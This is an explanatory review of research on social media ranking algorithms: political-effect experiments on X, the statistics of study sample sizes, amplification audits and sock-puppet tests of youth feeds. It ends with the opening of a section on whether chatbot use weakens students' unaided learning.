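About half of the participants shared their usernames, so the researchers could look up whom they followed. Among those who had started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of the people who switched to the algorithmic feed followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't switch. Switching the algorithm off had no such effect. At the end of the study, the share of posts by conservative accounts in the chronological tab was 9 percentage points higher for people who had spent the summer on the algorithmic feed than for people who had not. There had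 been no such difference before the experiment.

This could explain why the Meta experiments found no effect on political attitudes. If Facebook's algorithm had already led people to follow certain pages, a newest-first feed would still have shown them those pages. Gauthier and colleagues note that having people leave Facebook altogether reduced political polarization in a 2018 experiment. The explanation would also fit that result, since leaving a platform removes the followed accounts as well as the ranking.

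Differences between the platforms may matter just as much. About half of the posts in both of X's feeds were political, compared with 6.9% for the median Facebook user in 2020, so X's algorithm had far more political material to rearrange. The two sets of results conflict less than they first appear to, because switching on X's algorithm also had no detectable effect on affective polarization, the main measure in the Meta experiments.

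### Was it the feed or the people?

The main weakness in the explanation is that the people who started on the chronological feed had chosen it. They were slightly older than the others, more likely to have a degree, and more likely to use X for serious news. People who change a default setting may care more about controlling what they see, and may react more strongly when an algorithm takes over. Random assignment makes the comparison between the groups of 626 and 580 fair, but it doesn't make either group comparable to people who started on the algorithmic feed.

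Gauthier and colleagues tried to deal with this by reweighting the two sets of users to match on age, education and other measured traits. The difference between switching on and switching off remained. But reweighting can't correct for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, and the researchers accept that these could partly explain the difference. The philosopher Belén Laspra, who considered the study rigorous, made the same point in Science Media Centre Spain's collection of expert reactions, *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026).

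The table above offers some support for a lasting effect. After seven weeks, people who had switched to the algorithm gave political answers similar to those of people who had used it all along. Only the group that stayed on the chronological feed answered differently. An algorithm that changes people's opinions once and lastingly would produce this pattern. The similarity could also be a coincidence between two different kinds of user, since the long-time algorithm users were less educated and might have given those answers whichever feed they used.

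Researchers could settle the question by switching people to the algorithmic feed for seven weeks, then back to the chronological feed for another seven, and surveying them after each period. No group in this experiment made both switches. The experiment also may not have captured people's first encounter with the algorithm. The algorithmic "For you" feed was the default, so many of those who started on the chronological feed had probably used "For you" before and left it.

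Noncompliance is a smaller worry. About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time, and 89% of those who ran the browser extension were on the right tab when they did. Participants paid to comply may have exaggerated, and those who installed the extension may have been unusually conscientious. But using the wrong feed makes the groups more alike, so lapses would normally hide an effect instead of creating one. The results were very similar when the researchers estimated the effect for people who said they had complied.

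### How many people such a study needs

Group size matters more. Suppose a study has two groups of n people each and measures its outcome in standard deviations. If researchers repeated the study many times, the difference between the groups would vary by chance. The standard error, √(2/n), is the typical size of that variation.

By convention, a difference counts as statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, because chance alone would produce one that large only 5% of the time. For a study to have an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. This is because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. The smallest effect the study can reliably detect, d, is therefore:

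d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)

Solving for n gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

| Effect to detect (s.d.) | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 63 |
| 0.16 | 613 |
| 0.12 | 1,089 |
| 0.06 | 4,356 |
| 0.03 | 17,422 |

Because d is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024), which announced a contest to design better feeds, the Center for Human-Compatible AI estimated that recruiting and paying enough people to test one design would cost about $50,000. At that rate, looking for an effect half the size would cost roughly $200,000.

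Gauthier and colleagues did no formal calculation of this kind beforehand, and their budget determined the sample size. With about 600 people in each of the two groups that started on the chronological feed, a simple comparison could reliably detect only effects of 0.16 s.d. or more. If the true effect was 0.12 s.d., such a comparison had about a 55% chance of detecting it.

The researchers made their estimate more precise by adjusting for what they already knew about each person. For example, much of the variation in people's views of Trump comes from their party, and removing that variation makes the effect of the feed easier to detect. The published results imply a standard error of about 0.043, compared with 0.058 without adjustment, so the study could reliably detect an effect of about 0.12 s.d., which is almost exactly the effect it found.

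The true effect may well be smaller than the estimate. Even after adjustment, an estimate had to exceed about 0.08 s.d. to count as significant. If the true effect was 0.06 s.d., the study had less than a one in three chance of detecting it, and any significant positive estimate would have been at least 40% too high. The interval of 0.04 to 0.21 includes effects this small, but headlines tend to report only the point estimate.

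Among people who started on the algorithmic feed, each group had nearly 1,900 people, enough to reliably detect an effect of about 0.09 s.d. even without adjustment. A small sample is therefore a poor explanation for why switching the algorithm off had no visible effect. The evidence on followed accounts is weaker. The estimated increase in following conservative accounts was 0.17 s.d., but it comes from 556 people who started on the chronological feed, too few to reliably detect an increase smaller than 0.24 s.d. without adjustment.

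The shift appeared mainly among Republicans and Independents, with little change among Democrats, but the researchers say they had too few people to test differences between these groups reliably.

The result for polarization is much more precise because the researchers asked about it both before and after the experiment, so they could subtract each person's starting point. The published figures rule out an average change of more than about 0.04 standard deviations. The researchers asked about policy priorities, Trump and Ukraine only at the end. A future study could get a more precise estimate from the same number of people by asking those questions at the start too.

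### Reranking hostile posts without the platform's help

Gauthier and colleagues could compare only the feeds that X offered. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, described a way to test a feed that X doesn't offer. The final version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), appeared in Science. Participants installed a browser extension that changed the order of posts between X's servers and their screens:

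1. The participant opens the "For you" feed, and the extension intercepts a batch of about 35 posts before they appear.
2. It sends the text to the researchers' server, where a small language model picks out the political posts.
3. A larger model, GPT-3.5, checks each political post for eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party's supporters, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The system treats a post with at least four of them as hostile.
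4. The server reorders the batch and returns it to the browser. This adds about three seconds when the feed first loads, for everyone in the study.

The team ran two experiments in parallel in the summer of 2024, during the US presidential campaign. One, with 727 participants, moved hostile posts far down the feed. The other, with 529, added extra hostile posts that X had recently recommended to participants with the same politics. Each experiment had its own control group, whose posts went through the same process but came back in the original order. The team left everyone's feed unchanged for three days, then ran the reranking for seven.

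In the first experiment, the treated group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than the control group and afterwards rated the other party 2.1 points warmer on a 100-point scale. In the second, the treated group saw 23% more hostile posts than the control group and rated the other party 2.5 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that either change is equal in size to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties.

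Both results barely reached statistical significance. The interval ran from 0.15 to 4.06 points for the reduction in hostile posts and from 0.17 to 4.79 for the increase. Either result alone would be fairly weak evidence, but they come from separate groups of people, and the effects were in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. If hostile posts had no effect, both results would be significant in the predicted directions only about once in 1,600 attempts.

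The sizes of the effects are harder to explain, because a 23% increase in hostile posts apparently had as large an effect as a 91% cut. The inserted posts were among the most hostile available, so they may have been more memorable than ordinary hostile posts. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out that one effect was several times as large as the other.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, outside experts praised the method but doubted how far the result would generalise. Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist, noted that it covers only people who use X in a web browser and were willing to let researchers alter it. The researchers had also excluded the 26.5% of potential participants whose feeds contained less than 5% political posts. Walter Quattrociocchi, who studies online polarization,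 warned that a heated election campaign probably made people more sensitive.

It is also unclear how long the change lasted. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people the day after the reranking ended and did not follow up again. The reranking also changed the anger and sadness people reported when asked in the feed during the experiment, but those effects were no longer significant in the final survey. The researchers reply that a platform could use such a ranking permanently, so the effect wouldn't have to outlast it. That is reasonable if people don't get used to the new feed.

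### A longer test on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, addresses some of these doubts. It used a similar extension to test five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people from September 2024 to February 2025. One ranking moved compassionate or well-reasoned posts up and insulting ones down, and another added news from reputable outlets.

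Taken together, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 points on the 100-point scale. Stray and colleagues consider this similar to the two-point change that Piccardi's team found and a sign that such results can be replicated. The two figures are not fully comparable, because part of the narrowing came from people cooling towards their own party, while Piccardi's figure covers only feelings about the other party. Even so, all five rankings had effects in the same direction, which makes it less likely that the earlier result was a fluke.

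Although the new rankings reduced hostility, people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Their empathy for the other side and support for political violence didn't change significantly. The rankings also reduced time spent on Facebook and Reddit but increased it on X by about 20 seconds a day.

An effect of 0.027 s.d. is just below the smallest effect that the test of a newest-first feed on Facebook and Instagram could detect (0.03 s.d.), so the two findings are compatible. They seem contradictory only if the second is summarised as "no effect", a shorthand that Cunningham (2023) criticised in discussions of the Meta results.

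### What each design can show

Gauthier and colleagues tested the feed as X ran it, on phones as well as computers, so they estimated the combined effect of everything the algorithm does. A regulator judging the product would want to know that combined effect. But the experiment can't show which part of the algorithm changed people's opinions. The cause could have been the extra conservative posts, the missing news outlets, the activists, or more time on X.

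Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to rerank X feeds and isolate the effect of hostile posts. They found that such posts make people colder towards the other party, and a company could act on this by ranking them lower. Three-quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Because the experiment compared the reranked feeds with X's own algorithmic feed, it can't show whether that feed makes people more hostile than a chronological one would.

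The better evidence on that question is Gauthier and colleagues' finding that switching on the algorithm did not change polarization. This is compatible with hostile posts doing harm, because almost eliminating them is a bigger change than moving between two feeds that both contain them. The algorithm also adds entertainment, which might offset some of the hostility. Quattrociocchi draws a similar lesson from the wider literature, arguing that changing how much people see of each political side often has little effect, while changing how much animosity they see has a measurable effect.

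Like the Meta experiments, both designs miss any effect that works by changing what politicians and other users post.

### Do findings from 2023 still apply?

Celia Díaz Catalán, a researcher at the Complutense University of Madrid, told Science Media Centre Spain that X's algorithm is constantly changing, so the same experiment could give a different result today. The political scientist Kevin Munger writes in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that single field experiments are less valuable than he once believed because online platforms change too quickly for the knowledge to last. Results may also depend on the month. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a switch to a chronological feed and found that engagement fell on average but rose in about a third of the months.

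Independent methods let researchers repeat an experiment without a platform's permission. Joshua Tucker, who co-led the Meta studies, and his colleague Jennifer Allen discussed this in a commentary on Piccardi's experiment. According to *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), a summary by CSMaP, their research centre at New York University, platforms rarely agree to collaborate on such experiments, and even when they do, later changes to the platform may invalidate the findings.

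The feed's conservative tilt seems to have lasted. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research showing that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, before Elon Musk bought the platform. In June 2026, *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* reported that right-leaning posts were still 23% more common in "For you" than in "Following", with no significant difference for left-leaning posts. The audit did not measure opinions, so finding out whether the feed still shifts people's views would take another experiment, preferably with well over 600 people in each group.

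## Does ranking add harmful content beyond what users choose?

A man who follows ten conspiracy theorists will see conspiracy theories even in a plain newest-first feed. The ranking is responsible only for what it adds to that. To estimate the addition, auditors compare the ranked feed with a baseline and usually report an amplification ratio:

amplification ratio = share of harmful items in the ranked feed ÷ share of harmful items in the baseline

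A ratio above 1 means that the ranked feed has a larger share of harmful items than the baseline.

Suppose 6% of the posts in the man's ranked feed are harmful, compared with 4% of the posts by accounts he follows and 2% of all the posts available on the platform. His feed's rate is 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 times that of the accounts he follows, and 6 ÷ 2 = 3 times that of the platform. Both ratios are correct, but the second is larger because the accounts he follows post harmful material at twice the platform's overall rate. A company would probably quote the 1.5, while its critics would quote the 3. The 1.5 is closer to what ranking adds to his own choices, but it may be too low because the algorithm may have led him to follow some of those accounts, an effect Gauthier and colleagues found on X.

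The ratio also leaves out how many posts he sees. If he sees 200 posts a day in either feed, ranking raises the number of harmful ones from 8 to 12. If ranking also keeps him scrolling until he has seen 300 posts, he sees 18 harmful ones, more than twice the original 8, but the ratio is still 1.5.

Some audits use other baselines. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), an audit of X around the 2024 US election, compared left-leaning and right-leaning test accounts with politically balanced ones. It counted how often each author appeared per 1,000 posts and added one to both counts before dividing. An author who appeared five times in left-leaning accounts' feeds and twice in balanced ones would have a ratio of (5 + 1) ÷ (2 + 1) = 2 instead of 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5. Adding one avoids dividing by zero when an author never appears in the balanced feeds, but it understates the amplification of rarely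 seen authors. This comparison measures how X treats users with different politics but doesn't measure what ranking adds to a plain feed.

*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* compared what test accounts saw with the mix of videos that likes, views, shares and comments alone would predict. This comparison can show whether popularity explains a political tilt, but a video's popularity depends partly on how often TikTok has recommended it.

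### When the labels are wrong

Someone has to decide which posts are harmful, and audits often leave this to software. Suppose a program flags 80% of harmful posts but also flags 5% of harmless ones. In the example above, it would report these shares:

| Posts | Truly harmful | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked feed | 6% | 4.8% | 4.7% | 9.5% |
| Followed accounts | 4% | 3.2% | 4.8% | 8.0% |
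| All available | 2% | 1.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The ratio for followed posts falls from 1.5 to 1.19, and the ratio for all available posts from 3 to 1.46. False alarms add almost the same amount to every row, which pulls the ratios towards 1. Missed posts distort the ratios less. If the program missed 20% of harmful posts but raised no false alarms, the ratios would be correct.

This holds only if the program makes errors at the same rate in both feeds. If 4% of posts are harmful in each feed, but the program detects 90% of them in the ranked feed and only 60% in the followed one, where friends use slang it doesn't recognize, the measured rates would be 3.6% and 2.4%. That is a ratio of 1.5, even though ranking added no harmful content.

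Auditors can correct for such errors by having people check a random sample of posts from each feed. The true share is then the flagged share minus the false-alarm rate, divided by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. For the ranked feed in the table, that gives (9.5 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5), or 6%. But when harmful posts are rare, a small error in the estimated false-alarm rate can change the result substantially. If the true rate were 5% and an auditor estimated it at 4%, the ratio for all available posts would come out as 2.2 instead of 3.

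### Twitter's control group

The largest audit of amplification came from inside Twitter, which kept a random 1% of users on the chronological feed when it introduced its ranked feed in 2016. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021) compared this group with a sample of users who had the ranked feed, using tweets by legislators in seven countries from April to August 2020. The study covered political content rather than harmful content, but the researchers suggested using similar methods to study misinformation and hate speech.

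"Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter" compared the reach of political tweets among users with ranked timelines and users with chronological ones. Reach is the proportion of users who saw at least one tweet from a given set. The paper reports the ratio between the two groups as a percentage increase, so a ratio of 1.5 becomes 50% and equal reach becomes 0%. In six of the seven countries studied, ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. In Canada, it increased reach by 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. Ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones.

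Yet individual politicians' amplification had no significant association with their party. Parties can differ in amplification even when their individual politicians do not, because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose two politicians in one party both reach the same 10 of every 100 users on the chronological feed, and each reaches 20 on the ranked feed, so each has an amplification of 100%. If the ranked feed shows them to two separate groups of 20, the party's reach rises from 10 to 40, an amplification of 300%. If it shows them both to the same 20 users, the party's reach rises only to 20, an amplification of 100%.

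Reach, the share of users who see a type of content at least once, can also make rare content look common. In *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, channels in categories such as "Alt-right" and "QAnon" never made up more than 2.5% of recommendations, but over 32% of the audit's users came across at least one such channel.

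Huszár and colleagues also found that their results for American news outlets depended on whose political ratings they used. With one organisation's ratings, ranking favoured partisan outlets on both sides over centrist ones. With the other's, outlets on the partisan left got noticeably less amplification than most other groups. The two organisations mostly agreed on how to rate right-wing outlets, but not left-wing ones.

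Because Twitter chose the control group at random, the difference in reach comes from the ranking. But as in the Meta experiments, people in the control group still saw posts that friends with ranked feeds had shared. This probably made the two groups more alike and the measured amplification smaller than the true amount. Twitter had also used the group's results to improve its ranking, so the algorithm kept changing. Outsiders cannot set up such a group without the company's help.

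### Two feeds from the same person

Outsiders can instead collect a ranked feed and a followed feed from the same user at the same time, which controls for whom the person follows. In February 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues did this with 806 American Twitter users for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. A browser extension saved the top ten tweets of each person's ranked feed, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then judged all the tweets in random order.

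| Judgement | Ranked feed compared with newest-first (s.d.) |
|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Author's hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The standard deviations here measure the spread of answers about the newest-first feed. People here were reacting to single tweets they had just read, so these figures are not comparable with the effects on lasting attitudes in the experiments with Meta.

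The last two rows matter most for the question of choice. Participants wanted the political tweets in the angrier ranked feed less than those in the newest-first feed, and liked the ranked feed's tweets overall only slightly more. Ranking therefore did more than pick out the tweets people liked best from the accounts they followed. It added hostile political posts that these users had neither chosen by following someone nor said they wanted.

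The researchers also had GPT-4 label the tweets and got broadly similar results. Readers may misjudge an author's mood because of their own politics, while GPT-4 could not see images or linked pages. Since readers and GPT-4 are likely to make different mistakes, the similar results make it less likely that bad labels produced the findings.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of the roughly twenty that person had judged. It contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's ranked feed. But hostility fell almost entirely because the new feed had fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Giving people what they ask for may therefore make a feed more pleasant but also more one-sided. However, with only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, the researchers had few civil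 posts from the other side to include.

### Data donated by users

The extension in that study is an example of data donation, in which real users let researchers record what a platform shows them. Donated data can also reveal how a feed selects from the posts it could show. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems* used such data to compare the posts that appeared on participants' screens with everything the accounts they followed had published.

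Suppose the accounts a user follows publish 1,000 posts and 100 of them reach the screen, so the average post has a 10% chance of appearing. If 40 of the 1,000 are harmful and they appear at the same rate, the user would see four. If six appear instead, the amplification is 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5, which the paper would report as 50%. This calculation covers only posts from followed accounts on a desktop screen, so it leaves out posts the platform adds from other accounts.

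Donated data is valuable because it comes from real people with years of likes and follows, but they are volunteers, so they may not be typical users. In Milli's sample, 56% leaned towards the Democrats, compared with 43% of Twitter users in a national survey. The few people who see the most extreme material are also unlikely to sign up. Donations alone can't show why a feed looks as it does, since the user's behaviour and the algorithm's recommendations have influenced each other for years.

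### X's feed and its users' values

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) has this last difficulty. The researchers asked 715 X users how much they cared about 19 basic values from a standard psychological theory, such as caring for others and respect for tradition. An AI model then scored the posts in their "For you" and "Following" feeds for the same values.

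Posts from followed accounts generally reflected what people said they valued, but the ranking tended to boost values they cared about less. According to Petrova (2026), in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*, the ranking promoted posts about tradition, following rules and keeping society safe, and demoted posts about caring for others, being dependable and protecting nature. The mismatch affected supporters of both parties but was more than four times as large for Democrats, the researchers write in Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*.

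To look for a cause, the team recorded what participants did on X over the next 24 hours. The posts they liked or reposted generally matched their values. The posts they replied to matched less well, and those Democrats replied to were, on average, slightly at odds with their values. The researchers proposed that these replies create a feedback loop, in which X treats a reply as a sign of interest and shows the person more posts like the one they replied to.

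The loop is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The researchers did not vary how often participants replied, and they recorded the replies after collecting the feeds that the replies were supposed to explain. At least part of the pattern also has a simpler explanation. If X promotes posts about tradition and security to everyone, a woman who cares mostly about nature will get a mismatched feed even if she never replies. Petrova reports that the posts with the most engagement across X were closer to Republican values, so promoting popular posts to everyone could produce a larger mismatch for Democrats.

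Some accounts of the study go further than its findings. Stanford HAI reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but replies were a small minority of interactions, and the likes and reposts matched people's values. In their own article, the researchers call the weight on replies "the smoking gun". They could test this by asking a random half of the volunteers to go a month without replying to posts they dislike. If replying to such posts brings more of them into the feed, this group's feeds should become better aligned with their values than those of the other half.

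X did not respond to 404 Media's request for comment. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote that the finding about replies was "no longer true" after the change in favour of friends' posts. He said the change had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. He gave no data. In July 2026, the blogger thezvi found in *Twitter Thoughts For You* that accounts he followed supplied 37% of the first 300 items in his feed, up from 27% in an earlier test. This is consistent with the change, but it covers only one person's feed, and friends' posts can also be ragebait.

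Several of the same researchers compared X's feed with one built on users' stated values. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) let people choose which values to promote and reordered their X feeds to match. The new order's average similarity to X's was 0.06, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The two feeds therefore agreed about which of two posts should come first only about 53% of the time. This shows that engagement is a poor guide to the values people choose, but X's ranking doesn't necessarily work against those values, because a ranking that ignored them would also score about zero.

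### Bots that copy a real viewer

Comparing a followed feed with a ranked one works less well on YouTube, where people also arrive through searches and links from other sites. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to separate viewers' choices from recommendations as follows:

1. Take 120 consecutive videos from a real person's viewing history. The histories came from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing the research company Nielsen recorded.
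2. Have four logged-in bots watch the first 60, so that YouTube has the same information about each.
3. Let one bot carry on with the 60 videos that the person really watched next. The other three follow only recommendations. One always takes the top video in the sidebar, one picks at random from the sidebar, and one picks at random from the homepage.
4. Score the political slant of the videos each bot watched in the second half. The real viewer's score minus a recommendation bot's score is the part that the researchers attribute to the viewer's preferences.

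On the paper's scale, 0 is politically neutral and anything above 0.16 is far right. To take invented figures, if a viewer's second half averaged 0.18 and the bot's averaged 0.06, the researchers would attribute the 0.12 difference to the viewer.

The experiment used 125 viewing histories, 93 of them from people who watched a lot of far-right news. Bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real viewers watched. The difference was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. In another experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to a moderate viewer's videos. After about 30 of these videos, far-right videos had almost disappeared from the sidebar, but a few remained on the homepage after 90.

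These results are strong evidence against the claim that YouTube leads passive viewers to extreme videos. They are weaker evidence about people who already have some appetite for such videos, because the real viewers had also been seeing recommendations. Suppose a sidebar lists 30 videos and one is far right. A bot that clicks at random will choose it about 3% of the time, while a man who is drawn to it may choose it every time. The method attributes the whole difference to his preferences, but he might never have found the video without the sidebar. To measure what recommendations add for someone like him, researchers would need to see what he watches without recommendations.

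The experiment also has practical limits. The bots fit months of viewing into two or three days, and the researchers gave every video on a channel the same score. The findings apply only to YouTube since 2019, when it changed its algorithm to reduce views of borderline content.

### Test accounts and minors' feeds

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers invent the user. This is often the only practical way to study children's feeds, since few parents would let a research team record everything their child watches. It also lets researchers change one detail at a time, as *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (2025) did with age on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram. Accounts registered to 13-year-olds encountered harmful content more often and sooner than those registered to older users, according to *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025). If the accounts otherwise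 behaved alike, this is good evidence that the platforms' age protections were failing.

Many audits report how quickly the first harmful video appeared. In December 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published a test of TikTok with six accounts registered as 13-year-old boys in the United States, Britain and Ireland. The accounts paused on and liked videos about looks and muscle building. *TikTok Pushed Looksmaxxing and Self-Harm Videos* (Faisal, 2026) reports that self-harm content appeared within five minutes and harmful "looksmaxxing" content, about improving one's appearance, within eight.

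Those times are alarming, but they don't measure amplification. CCDH recorded 6,781 posts over two hours of scrolling, or about nine a minute per account if each account scrolled for two hours. If 2% of all TikTok videos were harmful, an account shown videos at random would take 50 videos on average to reach a harmful one, or between five and six minutes. To show that the algorithm added harmful content, the audit would need to compare the share of harmful videos in these feeds with the share in the feeds of similar accounts that ignored videos about looks. The times do show that a boy could see such content on his first day, since the median TikTok user watches around 90 videos daily.

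Percentages are more informative, though they depend heavily on the platform and the definition of harm. *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* describes an earlier ten-account audit of what boys and young men see. The problematic content it looked for made up 61.5% of the videos shown to the accounts on YouTube Shorts and 34.7% on TikTok.

A larger audit, *Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms* (2025), analysed data from 396 invented child and teenage profiles on YouTube, Instagram and TikTok, with 20 recommended items from each. There were enough profiles to compare groups, but 20 items are too few to show whether one feed got worse over time. The researchers tried to download the short videos in October 2023, at least four months after they were recommended, and about 4% were no longer available. If the platforms had removed the most harmful videos, the analysis would understate how harmful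 the recommendations were.

Test accounts posing as teenagers may not behave like real teenagers. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026), an audit of the Chinese video apps Douyin and Kwai, addressed this with a survey of 683 adolescents aged 12 to 17. Depending on the group, 55% to 70% liked videos and 38% to 51% followed accounts, so liking and following are realistic behavior for test accounts. But the audit used only one to three test accounts for some types of user.

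Audit results also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) tried to repeat earlier sock-puppet audits and found that their results reproduced poorly and held only for a short time. A regulator relying on such audits would have to repeat them regularly.

### New Instagram accounts in November 2026

Dupré (2026) reports in *Instagram’s Algorithm Is Promoting Antisemitic Content, Report Finds* that the Nexus Project, a group that researches antisemitism, opened several new Instagram accounts and searched for terms related to Jewish people. After less than an hour of watching antisemitic videos on one account, the group found that nearly every post in that account's feed was antisemitic. Meta replied that the report contained inaccuracies and that the prevalence of hateful conduct on its platforms had not changed since 2025.

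*I Created a Completely Fresh Instagram Account, Searched for Some Innocuous Terms* (Dupré, 2026) describes the reporter's own follow-up test, in which she searched for words such as "synagogue" and "rabbi". Within 20 minutes her feed contained antisemitic conspiracy theories, and within an hour it contained little else. She writes near the start of the article that all she did was search for neutral terms, but later says that she also tapped on some of the hateful posts and scrolled through accounts that shared them, without liking or following any.

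A test with one account was enough to show that Instagram had plenty of antisemitic videos, despite rules against them, and that its algorithm could fill a feed with them after less than an hour of mild interest. Meta objected that opening an account to engage with certain content "is not representative of any genuine, legitimate use case". Meta is right that the test doesn't show how common such feeds are, but a safety test doesn't have to reflect typical use, and a curious 15-year-old could easily tap on the same posts.

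A few test accounts can't establish how often ranking adds harmful content, even for people who behave exactly as those accounts do. If all of n identical accounts give the same result, the true rate could still be as low as 0.05^(1/n) at the usual 95% confidence level. This lower bound is 5% for one account and 61% for six, and it reaches 95% only with 59. Adding more identical accounts also wouldn't show how many real users behave that way.

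Dupré's test also cannot separate the effect of her searches from that of her taps. To do that, she would have needed to use some accounts only to search, some to tap on hateful results and some to tap on ordinary ones, such as the travel video about beautiful synagogues that also came up. If the feeds of the search-only accounts had filled with hateful content too, Meta could not have blamed the user's behaviour.

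## Does using AI assistants weaken independent reasoning?

An auditor can count the hateful videos in a feed, but weaker reasoning may not be visible on the screen, so researchers have to test the users themselves.

Cognitive autonomy is too broad for a single test, so researchers measure parts of it:

| Ability | Typical test | AI available during the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Solving problems alone | Score on new problems after the AI help ends | No |
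| Persistence | Share of hard problems that people skip | No |
| Resisting wrong advice | How often people follow an assistant that is wrong | Yes |
| Giving one's own reasons | An explanation or essay written without help | No |

Benchmarks such as ImpactBench (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) score how a chatbot behaves with simulated users and do not measure what a person can do after using one.

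### Why the AI has to be absent

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, separates the work someone produces with AI from what that person can do without it. The change in unaided ability is ΔK = K₁ − K₀, where K₀ is the person's unaided ability before a period of AI use and K₁ is that ability afterward. An excellent essay written with a chatbot is no evidence about ΔK, because the writer had help.

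People also learn and forget without AI, so a trial needs a comparison group:

effect of AI = average ΔK with AI − average ΔK without AI

In the basic design, researchers randomly assign people to practise with or without AI, then take the AI away and give everyone the same test. Ideally, they test everyone again weeks later. If practice raises scores from 50 to 62 without AI and from 50 to 56 with it, the effect of AI is −6 points. The AI users still improved, so they haven't lost a skill, but they learned less than they would have without AI.

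### A plain chatbot and a tutor

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) describes the best-known trial. It involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty mathematics classes at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised it, and then they sat a closed-book exam. Each exam question closely matched a practice question, and both the practice and exam scores counted towards students' grades.

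The classes differed only in the practice period. Some had their textbooks and notes. Others had a plain chatbot built on GPT-4, much like ChatGPT. A third set had a "tutor" version, which came with correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, and had instructions to give hints but not the answer. The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives these average scores out of 100:

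| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, no help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Tutor chatbot | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Students who practiced with the plain chatbot scored 17% lower on the exam than students who had never had AI, although their practice scores alone would suggest that the chatbot had helped. The difference was 5.4 points, or about 0.2 s.d., with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 10 points. The tutor group did about as well as the textbook group, with an interval from 3 points worse to 2 points better. The tutor therefore probably did less harm than the plain chatbot, but it didn't produce the learning that its users' practice scores suggested.

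Bastani and colleagues conclude that the main problem was students using the plain chatbot as a "crutch". Students most often just asked it for the answer. They might also have learned wrong methods from it, since it was right only 51% of the time, but they did not do noticeably worse on exam questions where the chatbot had made more errors of logic in the matching practice problem. The trial can't fully separate the two explanations, because the tutor version both had the right answers and withheld them.

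The exam came straight after practice, so the trial did not measure how long the difference lasted. The trial also covered only one subject at one school, when chatbots were new. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that they had tested "one tool with fairly simple prompt engineering" (Dolan, 2026, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*).

### Giving up sooner

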